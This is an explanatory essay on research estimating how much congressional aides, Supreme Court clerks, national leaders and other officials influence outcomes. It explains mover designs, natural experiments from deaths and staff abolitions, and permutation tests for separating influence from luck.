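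Montgomery and Nyhan then looked at members who did not yet share a senior aide but would within the next four years. The estimate was 0.027, which is again indistinguishable from zero but compatible with 0.043. In 2003–2004, the Congress used in the committee-chair illustration, the estimate for these future links was 0.215, slightly higher than for the actual ones. An aide can't make a new office resemble her old one before she has moved, so selection probably explains much of the similarity in that Congress. They think the overall pattern reflects both selection and influence.

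Their measure also can't show whether an aide made anyone more effective. If she brought bad habits from one office to the next, the two members would still become more alike.

### Experienced aides

Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, tested more directly whether members with experienced staff get more done. They added up the years that each office's legislative aides had worked in Congress and compared the total with the member's effectiveness score between 1997 and 2013. Because some members are keener on lawmaking than others, they mainly compared each member's own record across years. For the average member, the benefit was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

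Committee chairs benefited much more. A chair whose personal legislative staff had 7.5 more years of combined experience scored a full point higher, which is as much as an average member scores in total. This makes sense because chairs largely decide which bills their committees consider, so an aide who knows how to write a workable bill is more useful to them.

Among new members, too, an extra five years of combined staff experience went with a 10.7% higher score, though the interval runs from just above zero to 21%. The association had disappeared by a member's third term. This result is more exposed to selection, because a member is new only once and researchers can't compare her with herself. New members' legislative staff had 6.4 years of combined experience on average, less than half the figure for other members. New members who hired experienced staff were therefore unusual, and may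 have been more serious about legislation from the start.

Crosson and colleagues found no sign that larger staffs or higher spending on legislative staff made members more effective, but both chairs and other members were more effective when their most experienced legislative aide had served longer. This suggests that one person can matter a lot, though years of service only roughly indicate who that person is.

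### An equation for teams

Kao and Ji tried to estimate each aide's contribution separately. They used the House's quarterly payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover about 15,000 personal staff. About 2,800 moved from one office to another. They measured output mainly by counting the bills that the Representative originally co-sponsored, meaning that her name was on the bill when it was introduced. Offices averaged 16.3 of these bills per quarter.

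In the basic movers design, each official has an outcome of her own. Here there is one outcome for the whole office, so Kao and Ji add up the effects of everyone who works there:

office's bills in a quarter = sum of its staff's effects + office effect + quarter effect + error

The office effect covers the Representative and anything else that stays with the office, such as a safe seat or a committee post held throughout.

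Suppose offices A and B produce 20 and 10 bills a quarter. A staffer moves from A to B, and they then produce 17 and 13. A has lost three bills and B has gained three, so her effect is 3. The original gap between the offices was 10 bills, and she accounted for three of them:

3 ÷ (20 − 10) = 30%.

This is the staffer share, the part of the difference in output between two groups of offices that is due to their staff. The office effect accounts for the other seven bills and includes the effect of the two Representatives and any staff who did not move.

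Several people may come and go in the same quarter. If a second aide joined B along with the first, B's increase would be the sum of their effects, and to separate them researchers would need another quarter when only one of them was there. The equation combines all such comparisons. It can't separate two aides who always work in the same office at the same time, but this doesn't affect the staffer share, which depends only on their combined effect. More than 95% of the staff in the sample had a work history that nobody else shared.

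Kao and Ji estimated the staffer share for bills at 49% when they allowed for teams, but at 23% when they used the standard design, which treats the office's output as if each aide had produced it alone.

### How large the staffer share is

For each quarter, Kao and Ji divided offices into those above and below the median and estimated how much of the difference in output was due to staff, using two versions of the equation. The linear model estimates each person's effect separately, with about three effects to estimate for every ten observations, so an office's lucky quarter can inflate the estimates for its staff. The Bayesian model assumes that staff effects follow a common distribution and pulls poorly measured ones towards its mean. This reduces the influence of luck, which may be why the model's estimate for bills is lower.

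| Outcome | Linear model | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 49% | 37% |
| Bills leaving committee | 20 to 25% | 44% |
| Bills passing the House | 20 to 25% | 44% |
| Bills becoming law | about 40% | 53% |
| Legislative effectiveness score | about 40% | 29% |

Both estimates for bills introduced are fairly precise, with intervals of 42% to 59% in the linear model and 34% to 41% in the Bayesian one.

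The results for the later stages are less certain. Kao and Ji suggest that personal staff matter less in the middle of the process because committee staff take over the text and party politics decides which bills advance. They think personal staff matter more again at the end, when somebody has to negotiate with the Senate and the White House. That is plausible, but the dip appears only in the linear model, where the intervals are wide (15% to 58% around the 40% estimate, for example).

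A table in the paper's appendix reverses the main text's figures, giving 40% for passing the House and 24% for becoming law, so either the table or the text is presumably mislabelled. The same table gives only 14% for important bills, with an interval that includes zero.

These estimates use only staff who moved between offices. When Kao and Ji added everyone else to the Bayesian model, the share for bills introduced rose to 63%. They could include these staff because an office's output may also change when somebody joins or leaves Congress. But they had to assume that staff who never moved, joined or left during the period resemble those who did. Kao (2025) lists the study on his CV as a working paper, and the July 2025 version appears to be the latest, so the figures may change.

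### What a share of a gap means

A staffer share of 40% doesn't mean that staff write 40% of the bills, and the share can be low even when staff do nearly all the work. Suppose that the staffs of offices A and B each add eight bills, while A's Representative adds 12 and B's adds two. The offices again produce 20 and 10 bills, but the staffer share is zero because the two staffs are equally good. Office B would still lose eight of its 10 bills without its staff.

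The 40% is the combined share for the sampled staff in an office, not the share for one aide. The average office has about 13 staff, of whom about five are in the main sample. If two offices differ by 10 bills, a 40% share means that four of those bills are divided among the members of the two teams.

The remaining 60% does not measure the Representative's talent either, because a member who chaired a committee throughout the period would have a large office effect, and so might one whose excellent legislative director never left.

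The shares don't have to add up to 100%. Kao and Ji also divided the variance in output between offices, and attributed 37% to staff and 86% to offices. The total of 123% implies that the two effects partly offset each other, because productive staff tended to work in offices that would otherwise have produced less.

### Who adds the most

In the Bayesian model, the number of bills a staffer adds appears to vary enormously. The average staffer adds 1.39 bills a quarter, compared with about 14 for the average office effect, but the median staffer adds about 0.005, or one bill every 54 years. The low median is more plausible given that only about a quarter of staff work in legislative jobs at any time, and other staff, such as schedulers, aren't expected to produce bills. A handful of staffers add as much as a Representative, and on the curve that Kao and Ji fitted, slightly under 1% match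 or exceed the average office.

The exact number of stars is uncertain. Kao and Ji assumed that staff effects follow a log-normal distribution, which rules out negative effects and usually has a long tail of very high ones. When they assumed a normal distribution instead, the staffer share changed only to 43%, so it doesn't depend much on this choice. The claim that a few people are as productive as a Representative probably depends more on the choice of distribution.

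Job titles also matter. Compared with what they add in a typical non-legislative job, a given person adds three to four times as much in a legislative job but only 0.3 times as much when working as chief of staff. Chiefs manage budgets and personnel, so they may have little time for bills. Montgomery and Nyhan, by contrast, found that it was senior staff who mattered for effectiveness. The findings may differ because their senior group included legislative directors, and because a chief may do more to get a bill passed than to increase the number introduced.

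An aide's effect also depends on her boss. Kao and Ji tested a version of the equation in which the contributions of staff and Representative could reinforce each other, and found that they did. In the earlier example, the staffer who added three bills in office A might add only two in office B if its Representative is less capable. This fits the finding that experienced staff are especially valuable to committee chairs. But it made little difference whether a team's skill was concentrated in one person or spread across several.

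Kao and Ji could no longer detect an aide's effect on her old office's output as early as the quarter she left, while the effects of the Representative and the remaining staff continued. Any law she helped to pass stays in force, but she doesn't seem to leave behind better ways of working. Montgomery and Nyhan had assumed she would, since they expected her former office to keep resembling her new one. If Kao and Ji are right, that similarity must come from continued cooperation or from selection.

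#### Compared with whom?

In principle, an individual effect in this equation is a vacancy comparison, because it compares what the office produces with and without the aide, holding the rest of the team constant. In the main estimates, it is also partly a replacement comparison. Suppose an aide who adds five bills leaves and a newcomer who adds three takes her job, so output falls by two. If the newcomer never changes offices, she isn't in the main sample, and the equation doesn't account for her three bills. The estimate of the first aide's effect therefore tends to be two bills instead of five. This may be one reason the staffer share rose so much when Kao and Ji included everyone.

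### Why aides change offices

The design overstates an aide's influence if aides join offices that were about to produce more anyway. Suppose a Representative becomes a committee chair in January, hires a well-regarded aide the same month, and puts her name to more bills from then on. The estimate of the aide's influence will include an increase that came from the chairmanship.

Former staffers told Kao and Ji in interviews that the chance of promotion was the main reason for changing offices. An office normally has only one legislative director, so an ambitious assistant may have to leave if the director stays. The timing of a move therefore depends partly on who happens to resign elsewhere. But resignations elsewhere don't explain why one office hires better people than another, and a member who has just become more ambitious may be creating the vacancies.

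They also checked for earlier trends. They estimated each aide's effect using only odd-numbered quarters, then tested whether it predicted her new office's output in even-numbered quarters. It did so from the quarter she arrived but not before, though the result for bills becoming law was unclear because so few do. This is good evidence that able aides weren't joining offices whose output was already rising. It can't rule out the case of the new committee chair, where the change and the hiring happen together.

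To deal with such cases, Kao and Ji looked for moves with an outside cause. When a Representative loses an election, her staff need new jobs and often find them with other members from the same state. They also combined the usual flow of staff between each pair of offices with the number of people leaving the destination. From these they predicted who would move where. The predicted moves gave a staffer share of 85.5%, compared with 49% from actual moves.

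The 85.5% estimate is too imprecise to show that the true share is higher than 49%. A conventional version of the method gave an interval about 300 percentage points wide, so Kao and Ji used machine learning to predict the moves better, but the standard error was still large. They treat the 85.5% as a check on whether the main estimate is too high or too low. It offers a little reassurance that 49% isn't a gross overestimate. Direct studies of sudden staff losses, such as those caused by a death or an election defeat, are probably more informative.

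Another of Kao and Ji's checks appears to support their main result. They followed each aide through her first move, estimated how much of the gap between her old and new offices was due to staff, and again got around 40%. Moghani (2026), in *When Is the Mover-Design Event Study Coefficient a Place-Effect Share?*, gives a reason to be cautious about such agreement. He studied the standard version of this test, in which each person has her own outcome, and showed that the result depends on which places people move between. Two economies with identical workers and firms can produce different results if the patterns of moves between firms differ. In Dutch wage data, the moves were unrepresentative enough that the result couldn't be read as a share of the differences between firms.

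Moghani doesn't cover teams, but House aides' moves between offices are also restricted. In Montgomery and Nyhan's data, fewer than 50 of about 13,000 senior and policy staff worked for members of both parties. Kao and Ji acknowledge that the two kinds of share should match only if aides don't move in systematic ways. The main estimate doesn't depend on this check, so the problem leaves the 40% figure less well confirmed but doesn't make it wrong.

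### What else a bill count includes

An aide's measured effect includes everything that moves with her between offices. Suppose a trade association trusts a particular aide and gives her a draft bill every quarter, wherever she works. When she changes jobs, her new office gains a bill each quarter and her old one loses one, so the estimate includes those bills in her effect. Kao and Ji acknowledge that their estimates include such connections. This could matter a lot, since congressional staff estimate that a third of first drafts come from outside groups and experts. The credit is fair in one sense, because her office wouldn't have had the bill without her. But if the association would otherwise have given it to somebody else in Congress, she changed only which office introduced it.

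Co-sponsorship creates a similar problem. At 16.3 bills per office per quarter, the 435 House offices would produce about 28,000 bills a year. Kao and Ji put the total for both chambers of Congress at just over 10,000. The average House bill must therefore be counted for several offices. Some of those offices wrote it together, but others may just have signed it before it was introduced. An aide who is good at finding bills for her boss to sign will look productive even if she never drafts one.

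The effectiveness score avoids this because it counts only the bills a member sponsors herself. It is probably the better guide to an office's own lawmaking, and with it the Bayesian share is 29% instead of 37%. But the score covers a whole two-year Congress, so it is poorly suited to detecting changes in the quarter when an aide moves.

A Representative may also introduce few bills by choice, because she prefers investigating agencies or helping constituents. Her staff will then appear unproductive in a count of bills, however good they are. The count would leave out the work of an aide who spends her days getting veterans their pensions, for example. Research by Devin Judge-Lord and co-authors, as described by the University of Michigan's Ford School, found that additional staff support higher levels of constituent service.

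### Do staff change what the bills say?

Kao and Ji also estimated whether staff move bills to the left or right. They used DW-NOMINATE, a common method for placing votes in Congress on a left-right scale, to find the point that divides each bill's supporters from its opponents. They then treated the average position of an office's bills as an average of the views of everyone in the office, giving more weight to people with larger estimated effects on output.

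Across all offices, Representatives accounted for about 70% of the differences. Within each party, the staffer share was −22%, which means that staff narrowed the differences between offices. If the bills of two Democratic offices are 10 points apart on the scale, for instance, the Representatives alone would have put them 12.2 points apart, and their staffs brought them 2.2 points closer. Kao and Ji estimate, for example, that the New York Democrat Yvette Clarke writes more liberal bills than 98% of Representatives, while her staff are close to the middle of Democratic staff. They suggest that staff can be moderate because they don't face voters.

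DW-NOMINATE has a second scale for disagreements that don't follow the usual left-right division. On this scale, staff accounted for 78% of the differences across all offices and 84% within parties. This may mean that staff have the most influence on less partisan questions, but political scientists have struggled to work out what the second scale measures.

The left-right results are fragile. The point that divides a bill's supporters from its opponents may differ from the bill's own position, so Kao and Ji also estimated bills' positions from who co-sponsored them. The staffer share was then 1.5% across all offices and −3.8% within parties, and both intervals include zero. They also compared their estimates of Representatives' views with how those Representatives voted, and found a weak positive relationship for Republicans and none for Democrats. If the method can't distinguish liberal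 Democratic members from moderate ones, its estimates of how moderate their staff are deserve little weight.

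## Natural experiments with arrivals and departures

Kao and Ji could not rule out that a Representative hired a good aide just as she became a committee chair, in which case the aide would get credit for the effects of the chair's new power. A sudden departure can avoid this problem. If an aide dies in a road accident, the timing is unrelated to the prospects of the Representative's bills, so a lasting change in what the office produces is probably due to the aide's absence. This would be a natural experiment, a situation in which events outside the researcher's control assign people to posts nearly at random.

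How much a staff change reveals about the person's influence depends on why it happened when it did. An aide who resigns because her main bill has just died in committee leaves when the office's record is poor, regardless of her ability. A planned departure can be as informative as a sudden one if somebody fixed the date without regard to the policy, as with the three-year terms of South Korea's export managers.

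Researchers also need a control group, because other things change at the same time. Suppose an office introduces 12 bills in the six months before an aide's death and 8 in the six months after. Similar offices that lost nobody introduce 11 and then 9, perhaps because an election is near. The estimated effect of losing her is:

(8 − 12) − (9 − 11) = −2 bills.

The office would have lost the other two bills anyway. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the aide had lived. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more believable if the groups were changing by similar amounts before the aide died.

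If her job stays empty for those six months, this is a vacancy comparison, but if the office fills it within a week, it is a replacement comparison with her successor. Most real cases fall in between.

### Clerks who arrive on a schedule

US Supreme Court justices replace nearly all their clerks every year, which gives researchers hundreds of arrivals to study. But justices tend to hire clerks who share their politics. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, got around this by using the date of hiring. The former clerks they surveyed were hired an average of 10 months before they started, and a quarter were hired more than a year before. Clerks who arrive in July therefore reflect what the justice thought the previous autumn. If the justice's views have since shifted unexpectedly, he can't have chosen these clerks to match.

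Bonica and colleagues measured clerks' politics from their donations, scoring each donor by the candidates they supported. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation among all US donors. Of the 1,599 people who clerked during the period, 72% had donated at some point, compared with about 5% of Americans. The average clerk scored −0.50, slightly to the right of Bill Clinton's −0.68.

They combined these scores with justices' votes from 1960 to 2009, which other scholars had coded as liberal or conservative, and looked at how each justice changed from one term to the next:

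change in conservative vote share = effect × change in clerks' average score + justice's trend + term effect + error

The trend accounts for a justice who drifts steadily in one direction, and the term effect accounts for anything that moved the whole Court, such as an unusual set of cases. Clerks who were one standard deviation more conservative raised a justice's conservative vote share by an estimated 0.010 (standard error 0.004), or about 1 percentage point.

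On average, a justice's most conservative set of clerks scored 1.96 units above the most liberal set. Switching from the most liberal set to the most conservative would raise the conservative share of the justice's votes by about 2 percentage points from an average of 46.8%, or 4% more conservative votes. In a term of 92 cases, the average in the 2000s, that is just under two votes.

These figures are for a whole team. Most justices may hire up to four clerks, so replacing one with somebody a standard deviation more conservative moves the team's average by only a quarter of that. If all four have equal influence, the switch would change about one vote every four years.

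The effect was much larger in important and disputed cases. The table gives the change in a justice's conservative vote share, in percentage points, when the clerks are one standard deviation more conservative.

| Type of case | Effect in these cases | Effect in all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On the front page of the *New York Times* | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Rated legally major by *Congressional Quarterly* | 4.6 | −0.3 |
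| Not unanimous | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

For a switch from the most liberal to the most conservative clerks, Bonica and colleagues report 17% more conservative votes in high-profile cases, 22% more in legally significant ones and 12% more where the justices were more evenly divided. These percentages appear to come from the difference between the two columns. The first column alone gives nearly the same figures for high-profile and legally significant cases, but about 9% instead of 12% for cases that were not unanimous.

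Bonica and colleagues think the pattern suggests that clerks persuade justices. If justices were leaving decisions to their clerks, they would presumably do so in dull cases, but the clerks' politics made almost no difference in those cases. Another explanation is that dull cases may be easy ones, in which no clerk could have changed the vote. But the results for high-profile and legally major cases were similar when Bonica and colleagues left out unanimous decisions. The result for close cases is less secure, because a clerk who persuades a justice can help make a case close, for example by turning a 7–2 decision into a 6–3 one.

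The main result held up fairly well in other checks. A justice's votes were not detectably related to the politics of the clerks who served in the two terms before or after, as they probably would have been if the justice's own views explained both the votes and the choice of clerks. When Bonica and colleagues used only cases argued from January onwards, by which time the justice had usually hired the next year's clerks, the estimate was still 0.010, though less precise. The missing 28% of clerks probably make the estimate too small. A simulation suggests that the true effect is about 2 points if the clerks who never donated had the same range of views as those who did.

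The study measures only the influence of clerks' politics. A clerk who persuades a conservative justice to respect an old precedent may change the law a great deal without voting patterns showing it, because precedents can favour either side.

### Why an earlier estimate was larger

Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, had found a much bigger effect. They wrote to former clerks to ask which party had been closer to their views during the clerkship. Of those who answered, 397 chose the Democrats and 135 the Republicans. Peppers and Zorn used these answers to predict the party of the other clerks. They estimated that replacing an all-Republican team with an all-Democratic one raised the chance of a liberal vote by 13 percentage points, from 39% to 52%.

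That is a bigger switch than the one behind Bonica and colleagues' 2 points, but the difference in size explains little of the gap. Even replacing the most liberal individual clerk in their data with the most conservative, a distance of 3.2 units, would produce a change of only about 3 points.

A more important difference is how the two studies handled changes in the justices' ideology. Peppers and Zorn's main model used an ideology score that was fixed when each justice joined the Court. Suppose a justice moves left over 20 years. He casts more liberal votes and hires more Democrats, but his score stays the same, so his change of mind shows up in the model as influence by the clerks. Peppers and Zorn acknowledge this risk in a footnote. When they compared each justice only with himself, the estimate fell by about half, to roughly 6 points. That comparison doesn't remove the problem either,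 because the justice who moved left still has more Democratic clerks in his more liberal years.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the later study, by Bonica and colleagues. The effect was 1.7 points when they compared each justice with his or her own average, 1.2 when they allowed for steady drift, and 1.0 in their preferred version, which also uses the timing of hiring. The rest of the gap between the studies may come from how they measured clerks' politics. Party labels recalled decades later and donations made mostly after the clerkship are both imperfect measures, and errors in them distort the estimate more when researchers compare changes from year to year. The true effect could therefore be somewhat above 1 point, but Peppers and Zorn's 13 points is probably far too high.

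### The House abolishes its shared staff

A control group is harder to find when Congress cuts its own staff, because the cuts usually affect every office at once. An exception came in 1995, when Republicans, who had won the House in the 1994 elections, abolished legislative service organizations within days of taking over. Since 1979, some groups of House members had been able to register as these organizations, which gave them office space, administrative support and a way to employ full-time staff. They included the Democratic Study Group, the Congressional Black Caucus and the Republican Study Committee.

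*Congressional capacity and the abolition of legislative service organizations* (Clarke, 2018) compares members who had led these groups with similar members of the same party who had not, before and after the abolition. Clarke explains in LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* that the leaders became less effective by several measures. For example, leaders of the Democratic Study Group had been considerably better than other Democrats at getting bills out of committee, but lost much of that advantage.

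The obvious objection is that Democrats also lost their majority in 1995. Comparing Democrats with other Democrats removes anything that affected them all equally, and Clarke accounted for members' positions of influence. But leaders of a large faction may still have had more to lose from the change of power than ordinary members did. The timing wasn't random either, since the new majority had a reason to dismantle a group that helped Democrats pass bills. Clarke also cautions that many other institutions changed at the same time.

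A different bias could make the estimate too small. These groups supplied information to many members, so some members in the control group probably lost information too.

The study is more useful for judging whether staff matter than how much one staff member matters, because the leaders lost a team, its offices and its funding together. The House didn't refill the posts, so the result is close to a vacancy comparison, although leaders could presumably pass some of the work to their personal staff.

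### When a lobbyist's senator leaves

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24%. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator was more senior.

When a senator leaves office, a former aide who now works as a lobbyist loses a connection but still knows as much about tax law or Senate procedure. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues therefore conclude in their 2010 column on the research that lobbyists are paid more for "who they know" than for "what they know". Senators sometimes leave because their party is in trouble, which could hurt their former aides' business as well. However, Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an early version of the study, which also found that business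 fell sharply after a small group of unexpected departures.

This is good evidence that connections are valuable to lobbyists, but it doesn't measure the influence that aides have in office, because the senator leaves after the aide has already left. Revenue is also a poor measure of influence on policy. A company may pay for a meeting that changes nothing, or hire a well-connected lobbyist only because its competitor has one. An aide who persuaded her senator to rewrite a bill and then became a teacher would not appear in the data.

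The remaining 76% does not measure expertise either, since a lobbyist who spent years in the Senate will usually know other senators and their staff. The 24% figure alone therefore cannot support the conclusion that connections matter more than knowledge.

### Leaders who die in office

The best-known study of this kind is about national leaders rather than policy staff, but its design shows what researchers can learn from a death. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found 105 leaders who had died in office since the Second World War. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a worsening economy might provoke an assassination. They had enough data on economic growth to study 57 of the remaining deaths, which were from illness or accidents.

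The average change in growth after a death is not very informative. If growth falls by 3 points after a good leader dies and rises by 3 after a bad one does, the average is zero even though both leaders mattered. Jones and Olken instead tested whether growth changed by an unusually large amount in either direction. In simplified form, the variance of the change is:

2σ²/T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

The first part is luck, which depends on the size of ordinary yearly fluctuations in growth (σ) and the number of years compared on each side of the death (T). The second part is due to leaders, and depends on how strongly their quality affects growth (θ), how much leaders differ in quality (s), and the correlation between a leader's quality and the successor's (ρ). If leaders don't affect growth, θ is zero and only the first part remains.

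Jones and Olken found larger changes in growth than luck would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better raises annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially where leaders faced few constraints, but not in democracies. This may be relevant to staff, since aides also vary in how free they are to act. An aide's death would probably matter more in an office that let her introduce bills unsupervised than in one where several people reviewed every memo.

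William Easterly and Steven Pennings dispute the contrast between autocracies and democracies. They found that leaders' estimated effects varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies, according to Berry and Fowler's *Leadership or luck?* (2021). Growth is more erratic in autocracies, but Easterly and Pennings think less of that variation is due to the leader.

The design also can't identify which leaders were good. Suppose growth in a country typically differs from its average by 5 points in a given year, and researchers compare the five years before a leader's death with the five years after. Luck alone would typically change growth by about 3.2 points. If leader effects were as large as Jones and Olken estimated, and successors were no more like their predecessors than anyone else, the typical change would be about 3.8 points. It is impossible to distinguish the two cases using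 one death. Easterly and Pennings argue similarly in *Leader Value Added* that the deaths show that leaders matter in general but not how much any particular leader contributed.

The last term in the formula matters even more for staff. If ρ is 0.75, the part of the variance due to leaders shrinks by three-quarters. Many offices replace a departing aide with a deputy she trained, who agrees with her about most things. Her death might then change very little, even if the two of them had shaped everything the office did.

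### Dismissals

Dismissals are usually less informative than deaths, because a principal chooses to make them. A government that recalls its ambassador after trade talks stall has probably already decided to negotiate differently, so any change in the talks may have little to do with the new ambassador. A dismissal is more informative if the reason is unrelated to the policy, such as a scandal in the ambassador's private life.

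The US federal staff cuts of 2025 included removals of both kinds. The Trump administration dismantled USAID because it opposed much of the agency's work, so aid policy would have changed even if every official had stayed. Early that year, agencies dismissed thousands of employees who were still on probation, most of them recent hires. How many people a team lost this way depended largely on when it had last recruited. A researcher could compare two otherwise similar teams in one agency, one that filled its vacancies in 2022 and one that filled them in 2024.

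Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because courts ordered agencies to take back some of the dismissed employees, other staff accepted offers to resign, and those who remained often had new instructions. Recent hires are also likely to be among a team's less influential members, so the effect of losing them would be a poor guide to the effect of losing a senior adviser.

### Too few departures, and too much disruption

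Sudden departures unrelated to policy are rare, and researchers need many of them. For example, if the number of bills an office introduces each quarter has a standard deviation of 8, comparing the four quarters before an aide's death with the four after gives a difference in quarterly averages with a standard error of about 5.7 bills. If a typical aide adds three bills a quarter, researchers would need around 28 such deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even if the control group were perfect and no aide were replaced. They would usually need far more for a rare outcome, such as a bill becoming law.

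Departures are also disruptive in themselves. When a colleague dies, people grieve, search for her files and spend weeks interviewing candidates, so output may fall even if she contributed little. Researchers can estimate this effect by looking at deaths among staff who don't work on policy. If an office introduces one fewer bill after its scheduler dies and three fewer after a policy aide dies, disruption probably accounts for about one of the three. They can also check whether output recovers once a successor has settled in.

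Jones and Olken face a version of this problem, since a succession struggle could damage growth regardless of who had been in charge, and such struggles are probably worse in autocracies. They found that the changes in growth were sustained, which makes temporary disruption a less likely explanation. The clerk study largely avoids the problem because justices expect to change clerks every summer.

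Finally, the estimate compares an aide only with her successor, so it depends partly on how able he is. Averaging over many departures evens out differences in successors' ability when estimating the influence of aides as a group, but not when estimating the influence of one aide. Her successor may also be very different from the person who would have had the job if she had never taken it. The runner-up from five years earlier has probably found other work, and the successor starts with her drafts, her contacts and any agreements she had already negotiated. If he gets her bill passed in his first month, she will look unnecessary in the comparison.

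## Telling influence from luck

If 100 aides had no influence, some would still have excellent records. Suppose each aide works on four provisions, and every provision has a 50% chance of passing whoever handles it. All four provisions will pass for about six aides and fail for about six others. If a researcher calculated an average for each aide, differences between aides would appear to explain about 25% of the variation in outcomes, because four results are too few for luck to even out.

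Trends cause a similar problem. A mayor who takes office at the start of a boom will have several good years in a row whatever she does. To see how much this matters, Berry and Fowler assigned US mayors to random stretches of their own cities' histories. These invented terms appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment changes, the same share as the mayors' real terms. Part of the invented terms' share came from lasting differences between cities, but it was still 34% after Berry and Fowler removed those differences.

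### Shuffling the tenures

The invented terms are part of a permutation test, which compares the real data with many shuffled versions. Berry and Fowler first estimate person effects by calculating each leader's average outcome, then measure how much of the variation these averages account for. Next, they shuffle the order in which the leaders of each city, country or team served, keeping each tenure unbroken and at its original length. They repeat the shuffle many times, recalculating the averages and their fit each time. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that fit better than the real tenures. A small p-value means that outcomes change more at the real handovers than we would expect from luck and trends.

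Suppose an office passes 10 bills in each of its first two years, under one legislative director, and 4 in the third year, under another. The directors' averages fit these figures perfectly. If the two had served in the reverse order for the same lengths of time, the second director would have a year of 10 and the first would have years of 10 and 4, and their averages would explain only 25% of the variation. One office isn't enough to tell influence from luck, because the real order would fit better half the time even if the directors had no influence. With ten such offices there are 1,024 possible combinations of orders, and the real one would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting best by luck.

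Keeping each tenure whole matters because shuffling single years would scatter a boom across many leaders, and the real tenures would then fit better even if no leader had done anything. The test also needs tenures of different lengths. It wouldn't work for export managers who all served exactly three years in each country, because reordering them would leave the handovers in the same places.

### Who passes the test

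The table gives some of Berry and Fowler's results. The fit is the share of variation that leaders' averages appear to explain.

| Leaders | Outcome | Fit, real tenures | Average fit, shuffled | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.003 |
| US governors | Income | 16.6% | 15.4% | 0.24 |
| US governors | Property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 0.04 |
| US mayors | Employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.43 |
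| Chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 0.41 |
| American football (NFL) coaches | Games won | 35.0% | 31.8% | 0.015 |
| Professional basketball (NBA) coaches | Games won | 41.5% | 31.5% | under 0.001 |

For world leaders, only three of 1,000 shuffles fitted better than the real tenures. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, nearly the same as Jones and Olken's estimate from leaders' deaths. They found little evidence of an effect in countries that were always democracies (p = 0.51). The evidence was stronger in countries that were always autocracies (p = 0.053) and in those that switched between the two (p = 0.006).

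They attribute 24% of the variation in growth to leaders, but this is probably not a share of the variance. In the simulations behind this figure, as they describe them, an effect with one-ninth the standard deviation of the noise counts as 10% of the variation, though it would be only about 1.2% of the variance. By the same conversion, 24% of the variation is about 9% of the variance.

Governors affected state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but had no detectable effect on income or employment. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans barely changed the results for public finance and crime. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of six outcomes. Chief executives affected only one of nine, the amount of cash their firms held. If they had no effect on any of the nine, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one test would find an effect, assuming the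 tests were independent. Coaches affected how many games their teams won in all six sports competitions. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* (Smith and Gray, 2021) extended the test to Roman emperors and found that they influenced the empire's borders, especially in defence.

Mayors may still matter despite these results, because the test often misses small effects and measures only differences between the people who held the post. If elections reliably produce equally competent mayors, the test will detect no effect, even if a random resident would do the job badly. The same would be true of legislative directors if every office hired from the same pool of experienced aides.

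The test can also mislead if results determine who stays. If a minister dismisses an adviser whenever a bill fails, tenures will tend to end in bad years even when advisers have no influence. Berry and Fowler show that this can bias the test in either direction, but their simulations suggest that the bias is small for the leaders they studied. In the worst case, the test found a nonexistent effect 8.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

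Appointed officials' jobs can also depend little on results. Persano and Thompson (2025), in *Are Police Leaders Held Accountable for Performance?*, followed police chiefs in about 1,500 US towns and cities. Departments in the places with the least crime changed chief within two years about 28% of the time, compared with 31% in the places with the most. This may not hold for policy aides, who sometimes leave because a bill has failed.

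Like the study of leaders' deaths, the test can't show which leaders were good, even when the p-value is very small. Berry and Fowler say they can't estimate an individual leader's effect with statistical confidence.

### How much one record shows

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings tried to rate individual leaders. They first simulated leaders whose true effects they knew, with realistic amounts of luck. Judging each leader by average growth during his tenure was typically wrong by 3.2 percentage points, compared with only 1.5 for assuming that all leaders were equally good. An extra point of average growth indicated only about 0.18 points of extra contribution from the leader.

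Easterly and Pennings did better by shrinking each leader's record towards the average, though the typical error was still 1.3 points. They applied this method to 646 real leaders who had served at least three years and couldn't distinguish the contributions of 602 from zero. One was Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom. Chinese growth was erratic and was also high under most of the country's other leaders. The published version (2025) uses a more robust measure of uncertainty and still finds few leaders who are clearly good or bad for growth.

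Shrinkage works the same way for aides. Suppose that aides' true effects have a standard deviation of 1, and that luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each measurement. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from true differences:

1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 20%.

We should therefore expect an aide who scores +5 to have a true effect of 20% × 5 = +1. Aides with a true effect of +5 would be extremely rare, so a score of +5 much more often comes from a fairly good aide who was very lucky. If effects and luck both follow bell curves, an aide who scores +5 has a 13% chance of being below average.

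More data helps. If she averages +5 over four years rather than in just one, and each year's luck is independent, the noise falls to 1 and the reliability rises to 50%, so her expected effect is +2.5. But the average House aide stays in Congress for only about two years, and her luck may not be independent from year to year if she works on the same bill throughout.

The 20% also depends on assuming a bell curve. If a few aides really are as productive as a Representative, as the House payroll study suggests, this formula will underrate them. It will still be more accurate on average than taking everyone's record at face value.

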